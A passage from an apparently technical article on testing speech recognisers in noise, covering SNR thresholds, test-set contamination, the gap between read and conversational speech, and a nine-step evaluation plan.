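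These studies reached different conclusions about who hears better, but they used different sentences, languages and rooms. A 5 dB difference in threshold is easier to interpret than a difference in WER at one arbitrary noise level. The threshold still measures performance only in simulated noise, because the experimenter has to set the SNR.

### Old test sets and read sentences

A recogniser's training data may include a public test set. Radford and colleagues checked for overlapping transcripts only in TED-LIUM 3, a collection of TED talks, which they considered the most likely to overlap. They also note that commercial systems may have been trained on some of the public sets in their comparison. CHiME-4's recordings come from an archive and are less likely to be in a web collection than freely downloadable ones, but its sentences come from newspaper articles that may be in a language model's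 training data.

Familiar text would lower the WER on both real and simulated speech. It would probably help most where the sound is least clear, because the recogniser relies most on guessing there. The harder condition would then improve more, making the gap look smaller than it is with new sentences. To check this, the same people could read old CHiME sentences and comparable new ones in the same noisy place. If a pretrained recogniser did much worse on the new sentences, while one trained from scratch on known data did about equally well on both, familiarity would be the likely reason.

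Saini and colleagues prevent the problem by recording new speech and keeping the test audio private. Developers submit their recognisers, and the organisers run them. This excludes commercial systems that are available only over the internet, because testing them would mean sending the audio to the companies that run them.

Most controlled tests also use read sentences, a problem that new recordings do not solve. Whisper Large v2 had a WER of 3.9% on newspaper sentences and 16.9% on meetings recorded with headsets, an increase of 13 points. Its WER on CHiME-4's real noisy speech was 7.69%, about 3.8 points above its newspaper score. The comparison is rough because the texts and scoring details differ, but it suggests that, for such recognisers, moving from read speech to conversation can raise WER more than the noise of a bus or café does.

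### A short test plan

1. Record at least 20 intended users on the intended device, in the places where they will use it. Have them talk freely and also read a set of new sentences. Repeat the reading in a quiet room, and record the background noise separately.
2. Add that noise to the quiet readings at the SNRs estimated for the live ones. Score the clean, simulated and real readings, and report the gap with its sign. Score the conversations separately.
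3. Note the exact model, the date, all settings and the wording of any instruction. State whether anyone tuned the system on similar recordings.
4. Use one text normaliser for every system, and read through a sample of the remaining errors to see how many are only differences in format.
5. Report substitutions, deletions and insertions, and the WER that the worst tenth of utterances exceeds. Tay and colleagues found that with increasing echo, this figure rose faster than the average.
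6. Run ten minutes of background noise without speech through the recogniser and count the words it writes. WER is undefined here, because nobody spoke, so words per minute is a better measure. Include pauses and short commands in the speech test as well.
7. Test with and without noise removal, and with some of the original signal mixed back in.
8. Ask two people to transcribe a sample of the noisy recordings independently. Where they also fail, the recording itself may be the problem.
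9. Keep the recordings private, and send them to an outside service only if its terms exclude training on them. Replace some of them before testing the next version.
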